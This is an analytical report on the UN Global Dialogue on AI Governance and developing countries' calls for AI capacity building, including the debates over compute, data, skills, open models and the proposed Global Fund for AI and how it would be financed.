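# Global South Priorities and AI Capacity Building in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

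## How did AI capacity building become part of the UN Global Dialogue?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries should manage artificial intelligence. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states may take part. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and makes no binding rules.

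Much of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) sees the Dialogue above all as a place to press for capacity building. Capacity building means helping a country gain the infrastructure, data, skills and institutions to use, adapt, build and govern AI. A costly part of the infrastructure is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services needed to train and run AI models. Diplomats use the term "AI divide" for the gap between countries that can develop, govern and benefit from AI and those that cannot. Access alone does not close this gap, because a ministry may use a foreign chatbot every day while nobody in the country can test it in the local language, adapt it or draft rules for it.

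Capacity building became part of the Dialogue's mandate in stages between March 2024 and August 2025. Governments agreed on the aim early but committed to much less on who would pay for it.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, on 21 March 2024. The resolution passed without a vote and, like most Assembly resolutions, is a non-binding recommendation. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). The resolution linked safety and human rights to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on areas such as poverty,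 health and education that UN members set in 2015.

The UN General Assembly adopted the second resolution, the China-led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July with American support and over 140 sponsors. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and said the new one focused on capacity building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Assembly expressed concern that AI divides were widening and encouraged states able to do so to share technology "on mutually agreed terms", train staff, and set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. It also encouraged more financing but didn't specify an amount, a deadline or who should provide it.

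In a more pointed clause, the General Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Fu praised the American role in the negotiations but strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The two leading AI powers could thus agree to the same text on capacity building while disagreeing about who should have access to what.

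### The grievance over representation

The complaint was about money and equipment, but also about who had been present when governments wrote the first international principles on AI.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity, according to IISD, a research institute that tracks UN negotiations. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined which states were party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits on AI safety.

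Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all of them, while 118 countries were party to none. By UN regional group, those 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

These figures depend on the choice of sample. Only the seven members of the G7 could join a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven states could score seven out of seven. The Advisory Body also left out regional agreements, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two Assembly resolutions of 2024. Including any of these would have lowered the count of 118. Despite these caveats, the regional pattern holds, with rich countries having several forums for discussing AI with one another and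 most African states having only the UN.

Guterres gave a second figure at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. This is hard to believe if taken literally, because the whole General Assembly had dealt with two AI resolutions in 2024 and India had hosted a large AI summit in February 2026. Guterres probably meant the smaller intergovernmental forums, in which case his figure is close to the Advisory Body's 118. However, the Advisory Body's figure is based on signatures among all UN members in 2024, while his counts newcomers among the delegations that travelled to Geneva.

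### From seven proposals to the Compact

The Advisory Body launched its report on 19 September 2024 with seven proposals for new institutions. Three days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to Assembly resolution 79/1. The two texts were developed in parallel, and the Compact contains most of the proposals, usually in a weaker form. The right-hand column below follows the Compact's paragraphs as reproduced in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

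| Advisory Body's proposal | What governments agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | To establish one within the UN |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | To start one, at no stated frequency |
| AI standards exchange | To call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| Capacity development network | To encourage international partnerships on capacity building |
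| Global fund for AI | To request options for voluntary financing |
| Global AI data framework | To support representative data sets; the AI paragraphs create no framework |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | To request a proposal for an office coordinating digital work across the UN |

Only the panel and the dialogue came through as firm decisions. Both are cheap, since they consist mainly of people meeting and writing.

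In the Compact, governments pledged to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems. They encouraged partnerships to widen access to open models, training data and compute, and promised to promote cooperation on "affordable compute resources" and on local solutions that reflect linguistic diversity.

In paragraph 63, governments stressed the need for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the Advisory Body's idea of a global fund into account and complement the UN's existing funding channels. The paragraph created no fund, and no state promised to contribute. Guterres has since delivered the options report, which is marked as completed in the UN's tracker for the Compact, United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. His current proposal for a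 Global Fund for AI, including its voluntary character, comes from this request.

### The mandate of August 2025

Negotiators then took most of a year to settle how the panel and the dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The Assembly gave the Dialogue a purpose first and a list of subjects second. The purpose is to enable AI to contribute to "the implementation of the Sustainable Development Goals" and to "closing the digital divides between and within countries". Seven subjects follow:

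- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- capacity gaps
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Safety comes first on the list, but the grammar places even safety under the development purpose. A delegation that spends its speaking time on data centres is therefore well within the mandate.

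The mandate's item on capacity gaps repeats paragraph 61 of the Compact almost word for word. It covers the use of existing UN and other mechanisms to bridge AI divides, easier access to AI applications, and capacity in high-performance computing and related skills. The mandate leaves out the neighbouring paragraphs of the Compact, including the phrase on affordable compute and the request for financing options. UN agencies are to help "within their respective mandates and resources", and the Secretariat is to support the Dialogue from existing funds. The only appeal for contributions is for running the Dialogue and the Panel, including travel for participants from developing countries. Four donors contributed for Geneva: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

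Developing countries knew that they had settled for less than they wanted. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, but that nobody should mistake this for a compromise on its core priorities, including robust capacity building and meaningful participation. The European Union's speaker instead emphasized the panel's scientific independence and the presence of non-governmental participants, according to the UN meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

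The Assembly also left out some of the safety content of the original proposal. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year, one focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks, and had suggested that states use them to report serious AI incidents voluntarily. The Assembly settled on one meeting a year, lasting at most two days, and did not mention incidents.

### How the Dialogue works

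Resolution 79/325 created a companion body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present a report at each Dialogue, but they do not recommend policy. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to its *FAQ* on the Panel. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026, and the members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel is a modest form of capacity building for governments without AI specialists, since every state gets the same assessment at the same time.

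Two ambassadors, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, run each Dialogue. In 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Their preparations drew 1,532 written submissions, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. López and Tammsaar grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes: opportunities and implications; AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. The theme on divides combined capacity gaps with open software, data and models, linking two of the Global South's interests. A government and a non-governmental participant co-chaired each thematic discussion, and ministers made national statements in plenary.

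The Dialogue ends with a summary that the co-chairs write on their own authority, and delegations do not negotiate it, vote on it or sign it. The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, including the persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and they called sustained investment "essential". That language is useful for developing countries to quote later, but it does not oblige anyone to invest.

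The Dialogue was designed this way so that every state could attend without fear of what it might have to accept. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij writes that the universality that makes the forum legitimate also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, looks for common ground in the Geneva statements. It reports that human rights divided the delegations, and that the one recurring theme likely to yield commitments was universal access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it. If so, capacity building has a place in the Dialogue partly because states agree on so little else.

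### How many came to Geneva

Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar cited more than 4,200 registered participants from 1,800 entities and nearly 170 member states, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the summary's figures as more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. The summary's total is most likely lower because some people registered but did not attend, though several later accounts, including the one in EJIL: Talk!, treat the 4,200 as attendance. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives a third figure, 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, and attributes it to the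 co-chairs in conversation. The co-chairs' written summary is the better authority.

The Dialogue is open to all states, but even by the summary's figure, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

### The calendar after Geneva

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as its co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the General Assembly wants them to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second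 Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If developing countries want capacity building, or money for it, among the agreed priorities, they will have to secure it in those consultations.

No session after May 2027 has a mandate yet. Resolution 79/325 names meetings only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves any continuation to the review, although it uses the word "annually" and UN web pages describe the Dialogue as a recurring annual event. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 policy discussion in which participants contrasted this with the Scientific Panel, whose members have three-year terms. Panel members may still be in office after the Dialogue they report to has held its last meeting.

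## What do developing countries ask for, and what gaps do they point to?

In Geneva, developing countries asked for help with five things: compute, along with the electricity and internet connections it depends on; data, especially in local languages; skills; access to AI models; and institutions able to regulate AI. They largely agree on this list but disagree about which item comes first and how they should get it.

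The Group of 77 and China, represented by Uruguay, presented the broadest joint position. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc asks that capacity building become a permanent part of international cooperation, that voluntary financing for this work begin operating, that the Dialogue connect countries with practical help, and that UN bodies coordinate better.

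Individual governments gave more detail on 6 July in a session on AI divides, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). African states spoke individually rather than as the African Group. Neither India nor any small island state spoke.

Most of the figures below come from the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published on 1 July. The Panel warns that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings, so its figures on where chips are located are more reliable than those on how AI affects poor countries.

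### Compute, electricity and connectivity

The Panel gives two measures of concentration for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The remaining 10% is shared among Europe, Japan, the Gulf and the rest of the Global South, so most developing countries have almost none of it. These percentages are based on where the machines are located, and people can use them from other countries. A university in Nairobi, for example, can rent time on a server in Virginia, but it needs foreign currency and a reliable connection, and the server's owner sets the terms.

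New investment is unlikely to even this out soon. The acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, told the session that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Least developed and lower-middle-income countries attract only 10% of investment in AI, chips, critical minerals and clean energy, half the share they attract in other industries. A data centre needs steady power, cooling water, bandwidth, skilled staff and predictable data rules in the same place, and investors go elsewhere if any of these is missing.

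Many countries lack the earlier items on that list. Nearly a quarter of humanity still does not use the internet, according to eTrade for all. Lesotho's deputy communications minister said that the country had 100% connectivity but that only half its people had internet access, and that some had to walk to charge a phone.

Bangladesh asked governments to start the proposed Global Fund for AI and to give least developed countries access to compute on concessional terms. Nepal also backed the fund. Botswana's minister objected to the advice, heard several times that afternoon, that developing countries should find partners and work things out. The minister wanted something more specific and asked for a fund. The South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation set up by developing countries, also supported the fund in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence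 Governance* (2026).

Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, want public computing infrastructure for AI. CADE describes their proposal as a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. A central hub would coordinate a network of research centres open to researchers from developing countries.

Sharing existing compute costs less than building new capacity. The International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss-backed group of research institutions, told the session about African researchers who ran short of compute while building weather forecasts for farmers. The network linked them to Swiss supercomputing centres. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool machines and expertise. One of its examples, an African "AI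 factory" initiative, prices its services in local currencies so that users do not need dollars.

### Data and local languages

Of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, the Scientific Panel estimates that just over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations that AI systems need to include them properly. This estimate does not show what share of people AI serves badly, because it counts languages rather than speakers. A speaker from the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues said that the performance gap between dominant and other languages was not narrowing. He argued that developers cannot simply scale down a method built for a widely spoken language, because small communities have different data and use it differently.

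Lesotho's deputy minister, who also chairs an African Union group of communications experts, called data the main barrier, ahead of compute. Most public-sector data is scattered or unstructured. Lesotho therefore proposed an international framework for handling such data, so that any AI product could enter any market. The deputy minister thought better data and skills would create demand, which would then bring the compute.

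Lesotho hopes to make its data easier to use, while the South Centre is concerned about who will profit from that use. The South Centre wants countries to classify training data as a sovereign resource, control how others mine it and share in the gains. The G77 saw merit only in exploring a concept called "Data for Development".

There is also a dispute over who "sovereign" refers to. The Permanent Forum's speaker wanted communities to hold rights over their own data, and the civil-society coalitions also ask for community stewardship. A government that treats all data in its territory as a national asset could license recordings that a minority-language community would rather keep to itself.

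### Skills

Nobody in the session offered a measure of the skills gap comparable to the figures on compute. Speakers mostly reported how many people had been trained. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, said it had reached more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial officials, and the ASEAN Foundation reported 8 million people across Southeast Asia. Ethiopia has a programme for 5 million coders. These totals don't show what people could do after the training.

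Several speakers raised concerns about what happens after training ends. Algeria's minister described projects that train a small group, produce a report and then fade. A Philippine organisation that has trained over 400,000 people said that local governments had AI-literate staff but no budget to employ them. Egypt's delegate asked the Dialogue to judge capacity-building proposals by whether the training leads to real participation. Egypt had linked its own training scheme to a platform for freelancers and new tax rules for them, so that trainees could earn a living from their new skills.

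Emigration makes the problem worse. Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist on the Scientific Panel, accepted that trained researchers would leave Africa and asked how they could still contribute from abroad. He also wanted companies to put 0.5% or 1% of their after-tax profits into research, so that those who stay would have demanding work. The G77 and China similarly asked donors to support universities, research centres and regulators as well as isolated courses.

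### Access to models

Chatham House describes the practical choice for most developing countries as one between proprietary American systems and Chinese open-weight models. A proprietary model runs on its owner's servers, and the owner can cut off a customer. Anyone with enough compute can download, run and adapt the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot withdraw the model. The Scientific Panel adds that the developer also cannot see or stop misuse, and that users can remove the safeguards through further training.

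In Geneva, developing countries tended to ask for open models, standards and data. Bangladesh wanted investment in lightweight, cheap open-source models trained on the languages and circumstances of the Global South. Pakistan called open standards, data and models a "fair strategic equalizer" and offered to contribute its own work. The South Centre favours open source because it avoids lock-in to a single supplier.

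China's ambassador, Jia Guide, defended the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China is a leading supplier of open-weight models, so it stands to gain from this principle.

Egypt was more cautious about openness, although it has released a national Arabic language model, Karnak, as open source. Its delegate said openness requires safeguards designed in from the start and enough domestic capacity to use what is opened. The delegate warned that without infrastructure and skills, an open model only moves the barrier "from cost to capability". Peru's delegate gave nearly the same warning.

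### Institutions able to regulate

In 2024, 59% of all countries and 84% of least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The Scientific Panel, drawing on UNCTAD, reports that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Some governments have made progress since 2024. Nepal, which is about to leave the least developed category, cited a national AI policy from 2025, and Namibia is preparing a governance framework.

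A strategy is a weak measure of capacity because a government can publish one without employing anyone who can test a model. The Panel notes that most governments in advanced economies lack the necessary technical staff too. Moldova's ambassador told the session that an assessment with UNESCO had found that the country's public sector, companies and universities lacked capacity.

Urvashi Aneja, who directs the research group Digital Futures Lab, said governments, funders and development agencies are pushing AI into essential social services while underinvesting in oversight. She called this the "oversight gap". By oversight she meant testing systems, setting standards for government purchases, collecting incident reports and monitoring systems in use. Without it, she argued, untested systems harm people, the public loses trust and adoption slows. If she is right, a ministry that wants to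 adopt AI quickly has reason to fund a regulator.

Aneja asked funders to support local research organisations, professional bodies and civic technology groups, because these outlast any one government. She also wanted testing tools that people without technical training could use. The South Centre asks for a substantive role for developing countries in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. According to the deputy head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, developing economies already make up more than a third of the countries on the main international AI standards committee, though this share does not show how much influence they have there.

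### Where the countries differ

Brazil's ambassador for technology, Eugenio Vargas Garcia, argued that perhaps two countries in the world could master every layer of AI. He said the rest should reduce their dependence gradually and selectively, concentrating on critical infrastructure, building products where they have some advantage, buying from several suppliers and negotiating technology transfer case by case. He also said the UN already had the ideas for capacity building and needed to carry them out. He pointed to the capacity network, launched the day before, which two Brazilian institutions had joined.

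This approach suits a country with a large market, established laboratories and bargaining power. Brazil also helps other countries build capacity. Its national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House. Nepal's ambassador described remote mountain communities without basic digital services. A country in that position has much less to offer a supplier, which helps explain why Nepal and Bangladesh asked for a common fund.

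Other governments have different priorities. Oman is building linked data-centre hubs of several gigawatts and presented itself as a neutral place to host other countries' computing, so it is looking for customers. Pakistan's minister, who spoke mainly about power over AI, foresaw two parallel AI ecosystems with most nations stuck as "rule takers", and wanted emerging economies to help design models, data sets, benchmarks and safety regimes.

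Developing countries also disagree about technology transfer. The South Centre wants it "mandated", the G77 treats it as one part of cooperation, and Brazil would negotiate for it. The Dialogue makes no binding rules, so a mandate would have to come from elsewhere.

The closest thing to a common African position comes from ITU's own dialogue in 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) records African participants there rejecting passive dependency and calling for sovereignty and self-determination. In the later 6 July session, small island states were mentioned mainly by others. UNESCO's director-general named them as a priority, and Australia described the digital programmes it supports in the Pacific.

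### Access, capacity and dependence

The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that one speaker in Geneva put AI diffusion at 27% in the Global North and 15% in the Global South, and said the gap was growing. Closing that gap would widen access, but would not by itself let a government inspect or refuse a system. The Scientific Panel warns that a country relying on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines can gain access while losing practical control over standards, safeguards and how well systems fit local needs.

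El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the session that the government had given students 1.2 million laptops and tablets. Some students in rural areas played solitaire on them because they could not get online, so the government brought in Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Public-school students also have a free AI tutor from xAI, another Musk company, under an agreement between Musk and President Nayib Bukele. El Salvador has an AI agency and laws on data protection and cybersecurity, but the tutor and the rural connection both depend on Musk's companies, and the government would probably struggle to replace them if the terms changed.

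The civil-society coalitions see the South's dependence as built into the AI industry. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) says that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity. It says the South supplies minerals, land, energy, water and poorly paid labour for training models, but has little say over the results. On this reasoning, wider access to these corporations' products mostly brings them more customers.

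The coalitions therefore want governments to hold corporations to account and to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", the environmental law principle that richer countries should do more to solve a problem because they contributed more to it. Third World Network reports that they also want a worldwide halt to selling and using AI that seriously endangers human rights, including spyware and social scoring.

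The reply is that nearly every developing country lacks the means to train a leading model. The Scientific Panel thinks it may take coalitions of countries to gather the money, compute and talent. Countries can afford to adapt a shared or open-weight model much sooner, and local engineers learn by doing it. Aneja, though critical of the present arrangements, told the session that dependence exists in every sector and that what matters is whether a country can manage it on its own terms.

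This reply is partly persuasive. An open-weight model protects a country from suddenly losing access, and it allows local testing and adaptation. But the country still cannot reproduce the model, because the developer usually does not release the training data, and the country may have to wait for the same developer's next version. It also needs servers and engineers, which the poorest countries lack. Open-weight models are a sensible first step if they come with funding for both. Without that funding, a poor country will probably end up using someone else's hosted service anyway.

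In the *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by the African technology industry association AFICTA, business groups also accept that access to technology "alone is not enough". They propose policies that support investment and adoption, which is very different from what the civil-society coalitions mean by capacity.

### What the Co-Chairs' Summary records

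The co-chairs adopted the distinction between access and capacity in their September summary. Their first area of convergence is that AI holds promise for development provided that "capacity, not access alone, is built", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract from the UN's digital technology office (ODET). The summary also covers the main gaps developing countries described and, CADE reports, includes their calls for more investment to close them.

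The remedies in the four areas of convergence, at least as UN ODET sets them out, are vaguer than what developing countries had asked for. The G77 had asked for voluntary financing to become operational, but the co-chairs call for "sustained investment" without naming a fund or saying who would pay. The G77 and the South Centre had also asked for technology transfer, while the co-chairs refer to knowledge-sharing and "access to relevant technologies and resources". The areas of convergence include nothing about concessional compute for the least developed countries, data as a sovereign resource, a public compute facility or differentiated responsibilities.

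Some of this is to be expected, since a list of convergences has little room for contested proposals. But supporters of the Global Fund for AI cannot cite the convergences as backing for it. By the end of September, developing nations were again calling for a greater role in shaping AI rules, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the UN carried by Dunya News.

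## How would the Global Fund for AI and the capacity network work?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for basic capacity in the countries that have least, and he wants a network of national centres to share expertise. The network began work in 2026, but the fund is still a proposal. Guterres described both in report A/79/966, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which governments had asked for in the Global Digital Compact. The idea of a fund came from the Advisory Body.

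### Five tiers and a minimum

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers by their compute, data, skilled workers, national strategy, international ties and digital economy. Each tier attracts different kinds of funding.

| Tier | What a country typically has | Likely sources of finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unstable power and internet, scarce data, little expertise, usually no working AI strategy | Own budget, aid, philanthropy |
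| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or ministries, pilot projects, a few specialists | Own budget, aid, philanthropy |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or computing cluster, some start-ups, a strategy under way | Development banks, philanthropies and public-private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, stable power, access to advanced cloud services | As for tier 2, with more private money |
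| 4: AI developers | The means to train large models | Private shareholders and lenders |

Guterres does not assign countries to tiers, but he expects tiers 0 and 1 to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. Together these groups include 92 UN members. Membership in them is only a rough guide to need, since Singapore counts as a small island developing state.

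To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This consists of skills, compute, data, reusable models, a national strategy and international cooperation. A national AI centre would manage shared equipment, lead training and work out which sectors need help first. A health ministry with this capacity could, for example, adapt an existing model to local medical records, test it on a small scale and write rules based on the results.

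Guterres expects the minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first, despite differences in population and income. He does not say how many chips or trained staff it involves, or what it would cost per country. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the fund he proposes would be large enough.

Private investors rarely pay for this first step because the expected return is too low for the risk. A data centre in a tier 0 country has few paying customers and may need its own power supply. Guterres therefore recommends a small amount of local compute, topped up with cloud services. This is cheaper than a large facility, but it leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

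Other public funds may not fill the gap. An AI summit on Africa in early 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, but Guterres warns that several such funds have been announced without an identified source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing from the recent initiatives.

### Who would pay

Guterres wants an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and philanthropies. He also suggests several less conventional sources:

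- **Technology transactions.** A group of large technology platforms would donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of "relevant" transactions. Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar contributions.
- **Bonds.** Investors would provide money immediately, and donor governments would repay them over many years.
- **Debt swaps.** A creditor government would cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.
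- **Development banks.** These would lend alongside the fund's grants.

The proposal borrows from three organisations that finance health care in poorer countries.

| Model | How it works | Results | What the AI fund could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitaid | Receives money from a charge on airline tickets | Over $2.5 billion since 2006 | Very small contributions from a very large number of transactions |
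| Gavi's vaccine bonds | Donors make binding pledges for 10–20 years, and the World Bank turns these into bonds | Nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years | Early money for large projects |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | Pays countries as they meet agreed targets | Over $65 billion since 2002, in more than 100 countries | Grants tied to results, with independent technical review |

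Voluntary contributions may never arrive, or may stop. Passengers must pay the airline charge where a government imposes it, whereas a technology company could leave the AI scheme after a bad year. Gavi's bonds also depend on legally binding pledges, because investors need to know who will repay them. But the disease fund relies on voluntary contributions too, and it has paid out an average of almost $3 billion a year. Voluntary funding can therefore work on this scale if large donors commit to it repeatedly, but the AI fund does not yet have a large donor.

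Bonds and debt swaps have narrower uses. Bonds bring spending forward but do not add to what donors eventually pay. They suit buildings and power lines better than AI chips, which may be out of date long before the donors finish paying. A debt swap helps a country only if its creditors agree, and the country must still find the money to invest.

### An illustration of the sums

If $1–3 billion were divided equally among the 92 vulnerable states, each would receive about $11–33 million. Over the two to four years Guterres envisages, that is about $3–16 million a year. This is an illustration, not a UN budget. The money could pay for a national centre, training and a modest amount of compute, but it would cover much less if the country also had to fix its electricity supply.

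An equal split is unlikely, because Guterres speaks of supporting "a cohort of countries". If the fund chose 30 countries, each would get about $33–100 million, and 62 of the 92 would have to wait.

The contribution from technology transactions would raise $3 billion only if companies applied it to $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one. The amount raised would depend heavily on which transactions count as "relevant", and Guterres leaves this open. Payments that pass through a platform can add up to far more than the platform's own revenue.

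Unitaid's charge raised $2.5 billion over about 19 years, or roughly $130 million a year. At that rate, the AI fund would need about 23 years to reach $3 billion. The technology contribution could grow faster, but it would be unwise to rely on it for a fund lasting two to four years.

### Who would decide, and when the fund would close

An administrative agent would handle the money, and a steering committee would make the operational decisions. The committee would include donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of recipient countries. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments. Smaller donors and civil society groups would give their views through an advisory group designed to keep commercial interests from dominating.

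Guterres does not say how many seats each group would have. This matters to developing countries, whose complaints about AI governance began when others wrote the principles without them. The disease fund's board includes donors, governments that carry out the programmes, and affected communities. Guterres suggests "balanced representation" when he discusses copying that model, but he describes the AI fund's own committee less specifically.

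The fund could pay out in two ways. Under a conventional grant, a country submits a plan with goals, activities and a budget, and can then count on the money. Under a results-based grant, it receives each instalment after reaching a milestone, such as adopting a strategy or opening a computing centre. Results-based grants protect donors from paying for work that is never done, but a tier 0 government may not be able to reach the first milestone without money. A sensible compromise would be to pay for the basics in advance and tie later instalments to milestones.

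Milestones are also easier to define for diseases than for AI. A clinic can count the patients it has treated, but figures for compute, models and training "tell only part of the story", according to the Scientific Panel's brief of November 2026, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The Panel recommends test sets written with native speakers, which let a country check how well AI systems perform in its own languages. Results on these tests could be a better milestone than the number of people trained.

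The fund would close once it met its goals. By then, the countries it supported should have reached tier 1 and be better able to obtain development finance. But Guterres himself says that tier 1 countries also find it extremely hard to borrow from private investors. National budgets or development banks would have to pay for salaries, electricity and replacement chips. Unless someone agrees to cover these costs before the fund closes, its projects could fade in the way Algeria's minister described in Geneva.

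### Would it duplicate what already exists?

UN agencies already run many AI programmes. For example, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO assess how ready countries are for AI, and ITU coordinates a training coalition with 50 partners. Guterres lists duplicated administration and competition between funds among the risks of so many new initiatives.

The case for a separate fund is that existing UN funds have limited AI expertise, struggle to raise private money and do not always fund organisations outside the UN system. The Advisory Body found that no existing global fund had the scale and mandate for the job. Guterres also proposes a coordination platform, where funders would meet every quarter, compare plans and look for projects to finance jointly. The platform would have no money to distribute, and funders could ignore it. It could reduce accidental overlap, but it could not stop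 donors from running separate programmes because they want the credit.

### How far the fund has got

At the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, two months after his report, Guterres promised to begin consultations soon with governments and potential funders. In February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion at the AI summit in New Delhi, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). This was the top of the range in his report.

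On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Guterres said he would "soon" present recommendations for the fund and asked governments to support it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Four months later, the UN News report carried by allAfrica still described the fund as one he "has proposed".

By 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that Guterres had delivered the recommendations, and no government, company or foundation had publicly pledged money. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to find the donors.

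The AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November issued another appeal but did not create a fund. Its Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing. For small island states, this could be better value than a separate facility in each country, if members can agree on who uses the chips and who pays for the electricity.

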